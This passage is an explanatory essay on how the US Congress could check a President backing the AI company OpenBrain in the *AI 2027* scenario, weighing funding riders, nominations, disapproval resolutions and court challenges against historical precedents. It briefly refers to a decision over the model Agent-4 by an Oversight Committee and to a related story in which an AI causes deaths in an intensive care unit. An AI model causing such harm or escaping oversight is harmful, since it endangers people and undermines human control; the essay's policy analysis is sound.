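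Congress would have to vote on a larger sum. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, much of it for chemicals, minerals and missiles. That is more than twice the $13.1 billion that the Congressional Research Service could trace to Congress since fiscal 2020. According to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026), Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee, said in November 2026 that Congress was out of time for a reconciliation bill and that he expected a defense budget closer to $1 trillion.

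A vote wouldn't guarantee Congress control either. Republicans passed the $1 billion through reconciliation and left out instructions on how to spend it, because adding them could have broken the budget rules. The administration then chose the projects, including several in districts with close races. If Congress rescued an AI company the same way, it could pay for the company's models without a say in how the company tested them.

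### How Congress could block the President

The most useful distinction is whether Congress has to pass something. A President can veto a law, but he can't veto inaction.

| Method | What Congress has to do | Can the President veto it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the DPA expire | Nothing | No | Existing contracts and some powers continue |
| Refuse a nominee | The Senate declines to confirm | No | An acting official can often serve for months |
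| Funding rider, a condition in a spending bill | Pass the spending bill | Yes, with the whole bill | It can't stop privately funded work |
| Resolution of disapproval | Pass it in both chambers | Yes | An override needs two-thirds of each |
| Court order | Nothing, if a company sues | No | Companies that cooperate won't sue |

From January 2027, the opposition will control both chambers. It could refuse to renew the Defense Production Act, or demand limits in return for renewing it. Gridlock usually protects companies from regulation, but if it blocked renewal, the President would lose a power.

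The Senate can also use nominations to bargain. In 2023 Tommy Tuberville, an Alabama Republican, delayed more than 400 military promotions for most of the year to protest a Pentagon abortion policy. He eventually gave up without changing the policy. A Senate majority has more power than one senator, but the officials who matter in October 2027 would probably already be in office.

Riders on spending bills can work when the government is paying. Starting in 2011, Congress barred spending on moving Guantánamo detainees to the United States. President Obama objected but signed the bills, and the prison was still open when he left office. A rider would work less well on Agent-4, which OpenBrain runs with its own money. Cutting off the Pentagon's contract might remove the government officials from the Oversight Committee and leave the company to decide alone.

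Congress can pass a resolution of disapproval quickly and still fail to block the president. In February 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall. Within a month both chambers voted to end it, with 12 Republican senators in favor, but he vetoed the resolution and the House couldn't override him. The two new majorities would face the same problem, so being "too slow" doesn't explain this kind of defeat.

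A President can also decline to enforce a law that Congress has passed. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, but Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing it. An AI law that left enforcement to the President could also go unenforced.

Courts have stopped a President within weeks. On April 8, 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, a judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court ended the seizure on June 2. The majority gave weight to the fact that Congress had not authorized the seizure. Congress's inaction therefore helped the companies win, and no member had to vote during the crisis.

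Even a court challenge would be slow compared with events in the story. The steel case took 55 days from the seizure to the final ruling. In that time, OpenBrain would make almost eight years of algorithmic progress at its September 2027 pace. A judge could issue a temporary order sooner, but only if a company sued. Individual members of Congress usually have no right to bring such a case.

### Whether the story is wrong or incomplete

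One criticism of *AI 2027* is that a real Congress would be more active than the one in the story. The evidence is mixed. Some members would know more than those in the story, and Congress can pass a law in weeks if the President agrees. But if the President supports OpenBrain, Congress could quite realistically issue subpoenas in October and pass no AI law that month.

A second criticism is that this picture is accurate but incomplete. Before October 2027, members of Congress could limit the DPA, require reports on unreleased models, or pass a law that doesn't depend on the President's cooperation. None of this is certain, but *AI 2027* gives readers little sign that it is possible. This is the stronger criticism, because Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote the story partly to start a debate about how to steer toward a better future.

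The best defense of giving Congress a small role is that a story has to simplify. Kokotajlo told Frazier and colleagues that with infinite time they would have portrayed a whole range of possibilities, but they chose two "because we had limited resources". The executive branch also acts before Congress does. If a decision about Agent-4 has to be made in days, the President and the company will make it, and a chapter about a Senate markup would slow the story without changing the result.

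That justifies leaving out scenes from October. It is less convincing for the months before, when Congress could change what the President is allowed to do. Including Congress needn't take much space. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story on the blog of Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, uses one sentence to describe how Congress acts after an AI causes deaths in an intensive care unit. By the middle of 2027, Congress passes a "long-debated bill" that makes companies give their model weights to the Energy Department for national security tests and authorizes $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

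In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, mainly through an international agreement. Axios' *First look* listed a "gridlocked Congress" among the obstacles they faced. Kokotajlo replied that it was still good to recommend "what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.
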